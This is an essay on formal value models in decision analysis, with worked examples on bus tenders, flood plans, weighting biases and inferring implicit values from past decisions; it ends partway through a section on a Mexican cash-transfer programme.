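# Formal value models as aids to human deliberation

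## What a value model is and two ways to use one

A formal value model is an explicit, computable representation of what a person or group cares about. Given some options, it scores them, ranks them or produces comments on them. A weighted list of criteria in a spreadsheet is a value model, and so is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of texts. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on hard choices, build such models, and economists and AI researchers build similar ones called utility functions and reward functions.

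In target use, someone with a value model searches for whatever scores highest and adopts it. In advisory use, they show the model's output to a person who has to decide, and who may reject the output or change the model. The same formula can serve for both. The difference matters because maximising an imperfect model goes wrong in a well-known way, and it is not obvious how much having a person make the decision reduces the problem.

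A value model represents how much the possible consequences of a decision matter. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2012), in *Practical Value Models*, distinguish it from a consequence model, which describes or predicts what each option would lead to. A city buying buses needs a consequence model to estimate how often each type will break down, and a value model to decide how much money avoiding a breakdown is worth. An official can accept every forecast and still reject the resulting ranking of the buses because they disagree with the value placed on avoiding breakdowns.

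### A weighted sum and a learned preference

The simplest common form is the additive value function:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on criterion i, where a criterion is one thing that matters in the decision. The function vᵢ turns that level into points between 0 and 1, and the weight wᵢ sets how much those points count relative to points on the other criteria. Suppose an official is comparing two offers for a fleet of buses.

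| Criterion | Level worth 0 | Level worth 1 | Weight | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €30m | €20m | 0.5 | €22m | €26m |
| Breakdowns per 100,000 km | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Delivery time | 24 months | 12 months | 0.2 | 18 months | 12 months |

If points rise in a straight line between the two ends of each scale, offer A gets 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65 and offer B gets 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.70. The weights also contain a price. One million euros is worth 0.05 and one breakdown fewer is worth 0.0375, so anyone who accepts this model accepts paying €750,000 for each breakdown (per 100,000 km) that the city avoids. If the official would pay only half that, the weight on breakdowns falls to 0.15 and offer A leads by 0.575 to 0.55. (The weights no longer add up to 1, which makes no difference to the order.)

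A weight is meaningful only relative to the range it refers to. The 0.5 on price is the value of a €10m difference. If the scale covered only €1m, the same 0.5 would make every euro count ten times as much, so "price matters most" is not a usable statement of anyone's values until the range is given. The additive form also assumes that a gain on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels on the others, so it cannot represent an official who cares about quick delivery only if the buses are reliable.

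Even the choice of scale is a value judgement, and a user who sees only the weights will miss it. *Value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, a LessWrong post on a book by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, repeats his example of the objective "minimize the loss of life". Counting deaths treats a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old alike, while counting expected years lost makes preventing the child's death eleven times as important, because the child would lose 66 years and the older person 6.

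The learned preference model starts from choices instead of stated weights. People compare pairs of options, and a program looks for a scoring function r that makes their recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The rule is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of choice in machine learning. In that model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β ranges from zero (choice at random) towards infinity (always the best option). With two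 options, β set to 1 and r replacing U, the probability of x is exp(r(x)) divided by exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x)) gives the formula.

The model treats a person's mistakes as noise around a stable score, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real departures from the optimum are systematic. For instance, people respond to how someone frames a question, and they misjudge small probabilities. A function fitted to their choices captures these habits along with their values. The function is also harder to dispute than a weighted sum, because when r is a large neural network, the official has no figure like the €750,000 to examine.

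Some models don't use a score. *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, Tsoukiàs's history of the field, describes rule-based "outranking" methods, in which x counts as at least as good as y when a weighted majority of the criteria supports it and no strong minority blocks it. In argument-based models, preferring x to y means that there are more reasons in favour of x, and such preferences can be circular without the person being irrational.

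### Four questions that separate the uses

The source of the options is often the clearest sign that a value model is being used as a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, engineers fit a reward function to human comparisons and then optimise against it. The system being trained produces the candidate answers itself, and training shifts it towards whatever scores well. Its answers may include some that nobody imagined when the comparisons were made. In advisory use, people bring the options, and the model can help them think of more. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* counts better alternatives among the greatest benefits of stating one's values first. The way people frame the problem still limits which options they consider. In another example from Tsoukiàs, a client who wants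 to buy buses may choose one supplier, one offer or a combination of offers. If the client frames the problem as choosing a single offer, buying from two suppliers at once is never considered.

In target use, the choice follows a rule, which is to take the option with the highest score. In advisory use, a person chooses, and sometimes there is no choice to make. Tsoukiàs, in *Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues*, insists that the analyst who builds the model "makes no decisions at all" and that the client may only want to understand, justify or convince. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, gives the example of a model that contained no decision. It compared 20 recreational drugs on 16 criteria of harm, and its results cast doubt on the United Kingdom's 50-year-old drug classification.

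A third test is whether the model can change during the decision. In target use, it stays fixed while the search runs. Engineers may retrain it afterwards, but nobody concludes from the winning option that the weights must have been wrong. In advisory use, it is normal to revise the weights after seeing a result. The official who finds the €750,000 absurd goes back and changes the weight.

Lastly, someone has to answer for the result. An analyst who follows Tsoukiàs asks at the outset who decides and who will bear the consequences, and at the end makes sure that the client understands the results and feels ownership of them. In target use, someone is still responsible, but for having adopted the model, often without ever having seen the option it selected.

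### An official who always agrees

These tests can give conflicting results. An official may be free to depart from the ranking but buy the top-scoring buses in every tender. On paper this is advisory use, because he formally makes the choice, can change the weights and signs the contract.

If the person buying the city's buses is free to disagree with the model but never does, the effect is the same as target use. The city gets the buses it would have got if a program had placed the order, and any error in the model affects the purchase uncorrected. If the bidders know the weights, they can also design their offers to score well, so even the options he chooses from come from a search for a high score.

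A record of always buying the top-scoring buses doesn't show how a buyer uses the model, though. A colleague might have the same record because she reworked the model each time until its ranking made sense to her. Suppose a clerk types 0.03 instead of 0.3 for the weight on breakdowns, which puts Offer A ahead by 0.515 to 0.43. The first buyer buys A, while his colleague notices that the more reliable bus is getting almost no credit for its reliability and asks why.

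Whether a model's use is advisory therefore depends on how the decision would have changed if the model had been wrong. The rules must allow the decision-maker to overrule the model, but that is far from sufficient. Advisory use is also a matter of degree, since she might well catch a tenfold error but miss one of 10 percent.

### Where the advisory idea comes from

The classical decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s assumed a function that faithfully represents the decision maker's preferences, which then only had to be maximised. Someone whose preferences violated the axioms had to revise those preferences. Herbert Simon objected from 1947 onwards that real decision makers seldom have a precise idea of their problem and tend to settle for the first satisfactory solution. Bernard Roy, who introduced the outranking methods in the late 1960s, adopted the term "decision aiding" for a different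 approach to the analyst's work.

Tsoukiàs distinguishes a decision process, in which somebody decides, from a decision aiding process, in which a client asks for help and an analyst gives it using formal language. Together the client and analyst may produce a description of the situation, a formal statement of the problem, an evaluation model and a recommendation, and they can stop at any of these. His example in the earlier history is a patient with several possible diagnoses and several proposed treatments. A classical analyst assigns probabilities and utilities and finds the treatment with the highest expected utility. An analyst who works with the patient to construct the problem may discover that choosing a treatment was the wrong problem and that the patient needs a long holiday, which the classical analyst could not have recommended because it was not among the proposed treatments.

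Keeney argued in 1988 that it is important to have models of the values relevant to a specific decision, and that building one is complex but manageable. His claim was about making values explicit, and one can accept it without using the model's result as the decision.

Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, proposed a rule for when to stop developing a model. *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) defines a model as requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem build the model with an analyst and look at its results. If the results make them uneasy, they take this as a sign that something is missing or wrong and develop the model further. They also vary the inputs to see what changes. The model is finished when no new intuitions arise.

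In one of Phillips's cases, a British manufacturer had a product that brought in 70% of its revenue and had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months the board had refused every change to the design. Phillips and the managers built a decision tree, which dealt mostly with probabilities and profits and so was closer to a consequence model. The safer design came out ahead, but board members disputed the figures. When Phillips put in their own figures, the old product came out ahead only if three of them were changed at once, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the safer design at that meeting without having agreed on the inputs.

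In the early 1980s Robb Wilmot, the managing director of the computer company ICL, had £200 million to allocate to alternatives to mainframes. A few days after his team built a model, he came back to try other assumptions. He disliked some of the results, returned to the original and tried others. Then he told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do, and said, "I get to try out the future before I have to live it!" Phillips still does not know what Wilmot decided.

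These accounts are charming but weak evidence, because they are an analyst's recollections of his own clients, with no comparison group and, in Wilmot's case, no known outcome. The stopping rule is also weak, because unease can go away when the model has improved or when its owner has adjusted it until it agreed with what he wanted all along, and the two may feel much the same to him. *A theory of requisite decision models* offers a partial safeguard: a requisite model is more likely to be adequate if the contributors hold varied views and make good use of argument between opponents, and if the analyst stays neutral. A manager working alone at a keyboard meets only some of these conditions.

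### What goes wrong with a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when people or machines push a measure up for its own sake, it stops being a good guide to what it was supposed to measure. If a city pays its bus company for fewer recorded breakdowns, the company can repair its buses, or it can start recording breakdowns as scheduled maintenance. The law also applies when nobody cheats. Every value model is wrong about some options, so people who choose the highest-scoring of many options tend to pick ones the model overrates, an effect that can be analyzed mathematically.

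When a model is used only for advice, the official can refuse a bus that scores well but is plainly bad, and can then repair the model that favoured it. This works only for errors that a person can see, and only while the person's judgement stays separate from the model's. Someone who works with a set of criteria for years may come to care about little else, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Consulting a model can therefore avoid what goes wrong when it is maximised, as it did when one official caught the misplaced decimal point, but not when an official always agrees with the model.

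## Showing the trade-offs between options

The simplest way to use a value model for advice is to show people what they would give up by choosing one option over another. Decision analysts do this with a standard procedure called multi-criteria decision analysis. The decision-makers list their objectives, score each option against them and discard any option that another one beats on every objective. They then weight the objectives, and vary the weights to see when a different option ranks first.

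### Five flood plans

Suppose a town council has five plans for a river that keeps flooding. It begins by listing what it wants from a plan. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe two ways of doing this. The council can start from a broad aim, such as a safe town, and ask how to achieve it, or it can start from the plans and ask which differences between them it cares about. Broad aims may lead to criteria that are hard to apply to the actual plans, while criteria that come from the plans may be useless for the next decision. The council settles on safety, cost and habitat.

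Next it decides what 0 and 100 mean on each scale. For safety, 0 means that a once-in-a-century flood would reach 400 homes, and 100 means that it would reach none. For cost, 0 is €50m and 100 is €10m. For habitat, 0 is no restored wetland and 100 is 200 hectares. Points rise in a straight line in between.

| Plan | Homes that would flood | Cost | Wetland restored | Scores (safety / cost / habitat) |
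|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | €42m | 80 ha | 90 / 20 / 40 |
| B | 160 | €22m | 100 ha | 60 / 70 / 50 |
| C | 240 | €26m | 190 ha | 40 / 60 / 95 |
| D | 180 | €26m | 90 ha | 55 / 60 / 45 |
| E | 152 | €32m | 120 ha | 62 / 45 / 60 |

The council can drop D because B protects more homes, costs less and restores more wetland. B therefore dominates D, and no choice of weights would put D ahead. The councillors can see this without agreeing on how much a home or a hectare of wetland is worth.

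To find the weights, an analyst asks the councillors to imagine a plan at the bottom of all three scales, which would leave 400 homes to flood, cost €50m and restore no habitat. The analyst then asks which one criterion they would move to the top of its scale. They pick safety, and the analyst gives that change, or swing, 100 points. The councillors judge the swing in cost, from €50m to €10m, to be worth 60 points, and the swing in habitat 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives "swing weights" of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for habitat. These numbers imply that improving both cost and habitat from worst to best is worth exactly as much to the councillors as improving safety from worst to best. If the councillors compare the two directly and disagree, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

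Trade-off weighting is an alternative in which the analyst asks how much of one outcome would offset another, and works out the weights from the answer. For example, the analyst might ask how much extra spending would exactly cancel the benefit of 100 fewer flooded homes.

With the swing weights, B gets 61 points, A 59, C 57, E 56.5 and D 54.5.

### What a ranking leaves out

A council that saw only those totals would probably choose B, regard A as a close second and think of C and E as about equally good. Much of this changes once the analyst varies the weights, which is known as sensitivity analysis. Let w be the weight on safety, and keep cost and habitat in the ratio 3:2. The totals for the three leading plans are then:

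A = 28 + 62w

B = 62 − 2w

C = 74 − 34w

C leads when w is below 0.375, B leads from there to about 0.531, and A leads above that. The council's weight of 0.5 is close to the top of B's range, so B's lead over A depends on a fairly exact opinion about safety.

The same limits can be put in euros, since few councillors have an opinion about whether w should be 0.50 or 0.54. At the council's weights, keeping one home dry is worth about €167,000. If the relative weights of cost and habitat stay the same, C is the best plan for a council that would pay less than €100,000 to keep a home dry, B is best between €100,000 and about €189,000, and A is best above that. Of the two leading plans, A would keep 120 more homes dry than B, but it would cost €20m more and result in 20 hectares less wetland.

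Suppose the council keeps the weight on safety at 0.5 but decides that habitat matters more than it thought, and moves 0.1 of the weight from cost to habitat. A now leads with 61 points, followed by C with 60.5 and B with 59. This is surprising because A restores the least wetland of any plan. A gains because the extra weight on habitat came from cost, the criterion on which A is furthest behind B.

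E was only half a point behind C in the ranking, but no set of weights puts it first. Although no single plan dominates E, a blend of 40% of A, 20% of B and 40% of C would score 64 on safety, 46 on cost and 64 on habitat, which beats E on every criterion. The blend can't be built, but under any weights its total is an average of the totals of A, B and C, so at least one of those three must score at least as high as the blend and therefore higher than E.

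This only rules E out for people whose values fit a weighted sum. E is the only plan that satisfies a councillor who insists on fewer than 155 flooded homes and at least 110 hectares of wetland. If the councillors keep coming back to E after seeing the analysis, they may care about minimum levels or about something missing from the three criteria, and the analyst should find out which. People building a requisite model treat this kind of unease as a reason to keep working on it.

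### Objectives that people forget

The council's list is probably missing something. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school. The students then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched these to their own lists. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one objective that they later ranked in their top five.

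Students who had just seen which objectives were their own might have ranked those higher out of pride. In a second study, executive MBA students therefore did the ranking about a week later, by email. This time 35% had failed to think of the objective they ranked first, compared with 10% in the first study. In the third study, 28 students who still had to choose a summer internship were given a week to think about their objectives. The average student ticked 14.8 objectives, but 7.9 of these were missing from the student's own list. The students rated the missing ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance and their own 7.4.

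Ticking an objective is easier than remembering it, and some students may have ticked objectives because they sounded sensible. The researchers added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the importance ratings in the third study to catch careless answers. Students rated it only 2.9, so they weren't calling everything important. But the researchers did not measure in any of the three studies whether a fuller list changes people's choices or improves them.

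In the flood example, adding a criterion could easily change how a dominated option compares with the others. Suppose the council forgot about disruption during construction, and D scores 100 on that while B scores 0. D is then no longer dominated, and it overtakes B if disruption gets just over 6% of the total weight. Analysts who drop a dominated option should keep a note of it in case they add criteria later.

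Asking people to check their lists of objectives for omissions adds little. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship and then gave them one of six prompts to add more. Students asked to review their list and add anything missing added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who were told that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and were asked for at least nine more, added an average of 4.87 and rated them about as important as their original objectives.

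In another of the 2010 experiments, seeing examples made students miss more objectives. Those who saw four sample objectives before they started missed an average of 10.8 relevant ones, while those who saw none missed 7.9. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples kept people thinking about the same few topics. They advise people to write a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at a checklist or talk to the rest of the group.

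### How the layout of the questions changes the weights

When a criterion is split into parts, people tend to give the parts together more weight than they would give the undivided criterion. Morton and Fasolo cite several studies for this conclusion, including Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, which examined how weights change when objectives are specified in more detail. One explanation is that people start by giving everything on the list equal weight and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases a correction method on this explanation.

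The flood plans show how much this could matter. Suppose the councillors' considered weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and assume for illustration that they move only halfway there from equal weights. The analyst may list safety as one item, two (such as homes and roads) or three, without changing any plan's overall safety score.

| Safety appears as | Weight on safety / cost / habitat | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
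| One item | 0.417 / 0.317 / 0.267 | 54.5 | 60.5 | **61.0** |
| Two items | 0.500 / 0.275 / 0.225 | 59.5 | **60.5** | 57.9 |
| Three items | 0.550 / 0.250 / 0.200 | **62.5** | 60.5 | 56.0 |

Each plan wins once, depending only on how many lines the analyst used for safety. An analyst could therefore get a preferred result by choosing the number of lines, without changing any scores.

It is less certain how many individuals have this bias. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that averages across large groups tend towards even weights. If the average is close to even, a criterion that takes up three of the five lines will get about three fifths of the weight, even if no single person reasons that way. A council of nine would be safer asking each member for weights under two different layouts than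 assuming that everyone has the bias.

As with the price of the buses, a criterion's weight should shrink when the range of its scale does. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on whether people adjust their weights in this way. Researchers measure the adjustment with an index that is 1 when it is as large as theory requires and 0 when there is none. The index was 0.12 when people simply said how important each criterion was. It reached 0.62 for swing weights and was between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights. These are the better figures in the literature. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists other experiments, two of which had an average of 0.34.

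Monat shows how adjusting the weights too little can affect a choice between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70% of the importance, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. If the cheapest car, a Cavalier, scores 10 for price and the most expensive, an Accord, scores 0, the $200 difference decides the purchase, and the Cavalier wins even though it is worse than the Accord on everything else. Monat also gives the weights that would follow from an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting. With these weights, the Cavalier still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9. With the full adjustment, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8.

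Monat's solution is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine, then ask how important each criterion is. Wide scales keep a small difference in price from looking large, which is a good reason to use them, and the flood plans do. But Monat doubts that swing questions belong with such scales, because he thinks using both counts the range twice. In a weighted sum it doesn't, because each weight refers to a range, however wide the scale is. Morton and Fasolo refuse to answer questions about importance that don't specify the range.

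The scores can also be wrong. Morton and Fasolo describe surveys in which people would pay much the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. They also describe an "affect heuristic", by which people decide whether they like something and then score it well or badly on every criterion. This could make a well-liked option appear to dominate the others when it doesn't. Morton and Fasolo knew of no evidence on whether scoring the criteria one at a time corrects this.

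### Preferences that people form as they answer

To answer swing questions, the councillors need an exchange rate between homes and euros, which they may not have. Psychologists including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein have argued that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so their answers depend partly on the question. Carenini and Poole (2002) summarise this research for an AI audience in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*. They repeat a comparison of eliciting preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the analyst helps build something that wasn't there before.

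Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1991. People chose between a job with a shorter commute and one with more social contact. When the researchers told them that their present job had a short commute and little social contact, 70% chose the shorter commute. When the present job had plenty of social contact and a long commute, only 33% did. The two options were the same each time, but people were reluctant to lose whichever advantage they started with.

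The flood analysis could have the same problem. If the analyst presents A first, B looks like a plan that lets 120 more homes flood. If B comes first, A looks like a plan that costs €20m more. Councillors who feel losses more strongly than gains may stay with the plan they heard about first. An analyst can present the comparison both ways, but if the councillors' answers differ, it is hard to say which is the true one.

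This is a serious objection to the idea that a value model records what people want, but a weaker one to using the model for advice, because the councillors would construct their preferences without it too, probably with less care. Morton and Fasolo point out that unaided people often use simple rules that avoid trade-offs, such as choosing whatever is best on the most important criterion. Swing questions require them to consider the trade-offs. But the analyst who writes the questions has some influence over the values, and the council has no earlier values to compare them with.

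The council can check whether different questions lead to the same answer. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that methods with the same theoretical basis produce different weights, and ran two experiments comparing five of them. Trade-off questions may also be biased if people stay too close to the first figure they consider, a possibility Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) examine in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. If swing questions give the council a weight of 0.50 on safety and trade-off questions give 0.55, B wins under one weight and A under the other. The council would then know that its stated values don't yet settle the choice, and it could spend its time on the 120 homes and the €20m.

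Carenini and Poole also use the idea that preferences are constructed to question a shortcut in elicitation. A program could save people time by asking a few questions, finding others who answered similarly and filling in the rest of the model from them. Even if the result were accurate, the person would have skipped the thinking that the longer set of questions requires, and might neither understand nor accept advice based on it. They did not test this argument, but it is a reason to be wary of making elicitation too convenient.

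### Handing values to someone else

In *Managing Values in Science* (2024), the philosopher of science Eric Winsberg criticises proposals in which scientists disclose the values behind their work, or citizens supply scientists with values to work from. These proposals require people to write down their values for someone else to use. Winsberg calls this packaging values for transfer and considers it impossible in practice.

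He argues that to act on the public's concern for the environment, a scientist needs to know how much of everything else the public would sacrifice for it. The values she needs are therefore exact comparisons, and they have to cover all the later consequences of a decision. People may be unaware of how these values affect their choices. Values also affect every decision a scientist makes, including how to build a model and which results to endorse. Because people act on values and beliefs together, neither they nor an observer can reliably separate the two.

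Winsberg's main example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, with a predicted 20,585 fewer deaths over 20 years. The modellers grouped drinkers into five wealth bands. With ten bands, the model could have shown money moving from the poorest tenth of drinkers to the next tenth. Whether that is worth showing depends on how bad the modeller thinks such a transfer would be compared with the deaths the policy prevents, and on how much less the transfer would matter if it happened decades from now. If the public had sent the modellers a list of its values, the list would be unlikely to cover these judgements.

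If Winsberg is right, a council could not write down three weights, give them to an engineering firm and expect the firm to design the plan the council would have designed. But when it uses the weights for advice, the councillors are still there to make the decision, and they can get a long way with values that are far from exact. Suppose they will say only that the swing in safety is worth at least as much as the other two together, and that the swing in cost is worth at least as much as the one in habitat. This is enough to eliminate C and E. The most extreme weights that fit both statements are everything on safety, half each on safety and cost, and half on safety with a quarter on each of the others:

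| Weights (safety / cost / habitat) | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 62 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 55 | 65 | 50 | 53.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 60 | 60 | 58.75 | 57.25 |

In every row, B beats C and A beats E. All other weights that fit the two statements are blends of these three sets, so the same holds for them. Morton and Fasolo mention that modern software uses partial information like this to screen out options.

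Winsberg himself accepts that rough knowledge of someone's values can be useful. He imagines an expert on trucks who tells a pedestrian whether it is safe to cross. The expert values the pedestrian's life 1,234 times as much as crossing the road, and the pedestrian values it 1,269 times as much. The pedestrian can't work out what the expert would have said with slightly different values, but he can see that their two values are close enough for him to trust the advice.

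This reply doesn't address the value judgments built into the scores. An engineer decided to measure safety by counting homes in a once-in-a-century flood. That choice ignores smaller, more frequent floods and treats a house with one resident like a house with six. The councillors could vary the weights many times without discovering this. Winsberg tentatively suggests that experts and the public should make such choices together, but he worries about who would explain the options without slanting them and who would prevail when the two sides disagreed. A council that works with its engineers from the start faces the same difficulties, but it has a chance to ask why they measure safety by counting homes.

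### Criteria with no common scale

Some people refuse to weigh wetland against flooded homes because they consider the two values incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit in which to measure them. Winsberg quotes the philosopher Matt Brown, who holds that people have many values and no agreed, principled way of ranking them outside the situations in which they conflict. Winsberg disagrees because he thinks the right choice problem would always reveal a person's values.

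One test for incommensurability is to improve an option slightly. Suppose a councillor can't say whether plan A or plan C is better. If she considered them exactly equal, making A €100,000 cheaper should make her prefer A. If she still can't say which is better, she didn't consider them equal, and she doesn't rank either above the other. A weighted sum can't represent her position, because it either scores one plan higher or scores them equally, and any improvement to one plan breaks a tie.

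A decision analyst might point out that the council has to choose something, and that choosing A over B means giving up €20m and 20 hectares of wetland for 120 dry homes, whatever the councillors say about common units. But the choice doesn't show that they judged the homes to be worth that much, because someone who sees no way of ranking two plans may pick one anyway and feel that the other would have been just as reasonable.

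Another answer is to leave out the total and show only the separate scores, or the homes, euros and hectares themselves, as the table of plans does. Dominance still rules out D, because it compares safety only with safety and cost only with cost. E returns, because the argument against it relied on adding up weighted scores. The councillors then have four plans to compare without help, and people in that position resort to the simple rules that avoid trade-offs. A councillor who always takes the safest plan would choose A even if it protected only one more home than B for the extra €20m. An analyst who expects this can ask her how many extra homes would justify the €20m. She may be able to answer roughly even if she would never accept a weight.

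## Finding the values implied by past decisions

An analyst can try to infer how people trade one thing against another from their past decisions instead of asking them. This kind of audit is an inverse problem. The analyst starts with a record of cases and decisions and looks for the weights that best reproduce the decisions, rather than starting with weights and calculating which option scores highest. The analyst can then compare these implied weights with the policy the decision-makers say they follow.

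### Dependants and years of age

Suppose a hospital committee often has to choose which of two patients gets a scarce treatment. Its written policy is to prefer the younger patient, and to consider dependants only when the patients' ages are within five years of each other. The record lists each patient's age, whether the patient had dependants, and who got the treatment.

When two patients were the same age and only one had dependants, the committee chose that patient 69% of the time. When two patients were alike in this respect but ten years apart in age, it chose the younger one 60% of the time. The following logistic model, which has the same form as the learned preference model, reproduces both figures:

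P(first patient chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.8d + 0.04y)))

Here d is 1 if only the first patient has dependants, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The variable y is how many years younger the first patient is than the second. Real records seldom contain such neat comparisons, so a program has to fit the coefficients to all the decisions at once.

Dividing 0.8 by 0.04 gives 20, so in the model, having dependants counts as much as being 20 years younger. A 60-year-old with dependants and a 40-year-old without them have equal chances. Under the written policy, having dependants could never make up for more than five years of age.

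The trade-off depends only on the ratio of the coefficients. A committee with coefficients of 1.6 and 0.08 would make the same trade-off more consistently, choosing the patient with dependants 83% of the time when the ages were equal. The ratio can also be very uncertain. If the data are consistent with a coefficient on age anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, dependants could be worth anywhere from 13 to 40 years.

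The analyst should also check whether the model fits the committee's decisions. If it does, the committee should have chosen each patient about equally often in pairs where the one with dependants was 20 years older. If the younger patient got the treatment in nearly all of these pairs, the committee does not trade off dependants against years at a fixed rate, and may be considering dependants only in close cases.

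### Other explanations for the same record

Even a model that fits well can be wrong about what the committee values. For example, patients with dependants may typically have waited eight months longer than other patients, while the committee gave a weight of 0.1 to each month of waiting and none to dependants. If the record leaves out waiting times, the fitted model will have a coefficient of about 0.8 on dependants, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the committee favoured patients because they had dependants.

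Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Committee members who care only about medical benefit might think that patients with dependants are more careful about taking their medicine. If they are wrong, their error will look like a preference for parents.

Sometimes very different values fit the record equally well. Suppose that in every recorded pair, only one patient had dependants, and that patient was exactly ten years younger than the other. The coefficients 0.8 for dependants and 0.04 per year of age then give this patient a lead of 1.2. Coefficients of 1.2 and 0 give the same lead, as do 0 and 0.12. But dependants are worth 20 years in the first model, outweigh any difference in age in the second and are worth nothing in the third. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, so the analyst needs some in which the patient with dependants is older.

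AI researchers have the same difficulty when they try to learn values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of observed actions and searches for a reward function that would make those actions the best ones available. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives every outcome a reward of zero, because then no action is better than any other. Researchers therefore add criteria for choosing a single function, but these criteria provide no further information about the person.

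*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to jointly learn how far each action serves a given value, such as safety, and how much weight an agent puts on each value. People still supply the list of values. The researchers try the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers who choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The drivers' weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated, as they would be if the fastest road were usually also the safest.

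Learning both parts at once is closer to what an audit of real people would need, but it adds an ambiguity. A driver who avoids a certain road may care a great deal about safety, or may just think the road is unusually dangerous. In a simulation, researchers can check which explanation is right because they decided in advance what the drivers care about, but the hospital's analyst has nothing to check against.

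### Judges and models of judges

Some of these problems go away when the researcher writes the cases. In a method called policy capturing, psychologists ask someone to judge each of a set of descriptions, such as patients or job applicants, then fit a model that predicts the judgements from the features described. They can vary the features independently, so that youth and dependants don't always go together, and the judge has no information about the case, such as waiting times, that the model lacks. The judge may still guess at things the description leaves out, and may decide differently than they would for a real patient.

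Policy capturing can produce a model that predicts outcomes better than the person whose judgements it was fitted to. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted a linear model to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had estimated from personality test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the models' estimates had one of 0.31. The models contained no medical knowledge beyond what the clinicians had put into their judgements, but they always produced the same estimate from the same test results, which a clinician who is tired or has just seen a memorable patient may not do.

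A model can match or beat a clinician without having the clinician's weights, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has found the clinician's real policy and removed the noise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that, on the same diagnoses, models whose weights were random except for having the right sign had an average correlation of 0.30, and a model with equal weights reached 0.34. This is convenient for anyone who only wants good predictions, but it should concern an auditor, because very different weights are likely to reproduce a judge's decisions almost equally well too.

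Both results also depend on having a diagnosis to compare the judgements with, and the hospital committee has no equivalent. Survival records could show whether it was right about who would live longest, but no later event will show how much dependants should have counted. When the committee departs from its fitted model, it may be inconsistent, or it may have noticed something about a patient that the model leaves out. Following the model would remove both kinds of departure, and without an outcome to check, nobody could tell whether the decisions had improved.

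The committee could measure its inconsistency by judging some cases again a few months later, with the names removed. A different answer might still mean that members had changed their minds for good reasons.

### Whom a cash programme favoured

The hospital's record shows whom the committee chose, but not how much each patient stood to gain. This matters because policymakers can put a group first either because they value that group more or because it benefits more. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) try to separate these two reasons in the case of PROGRESA, a programme that the Mexican government began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time), subject to conditions on doctor's visits and school attendance. A poverty score determined which households had priority.

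The researchers could estimate how much different types of household gained because officials had randomly chosen when each village joined the programme. Of 506 villages, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. The researchers used data on 6,784 eligible households. On average, the payments raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per child, but hardly affected school absences.

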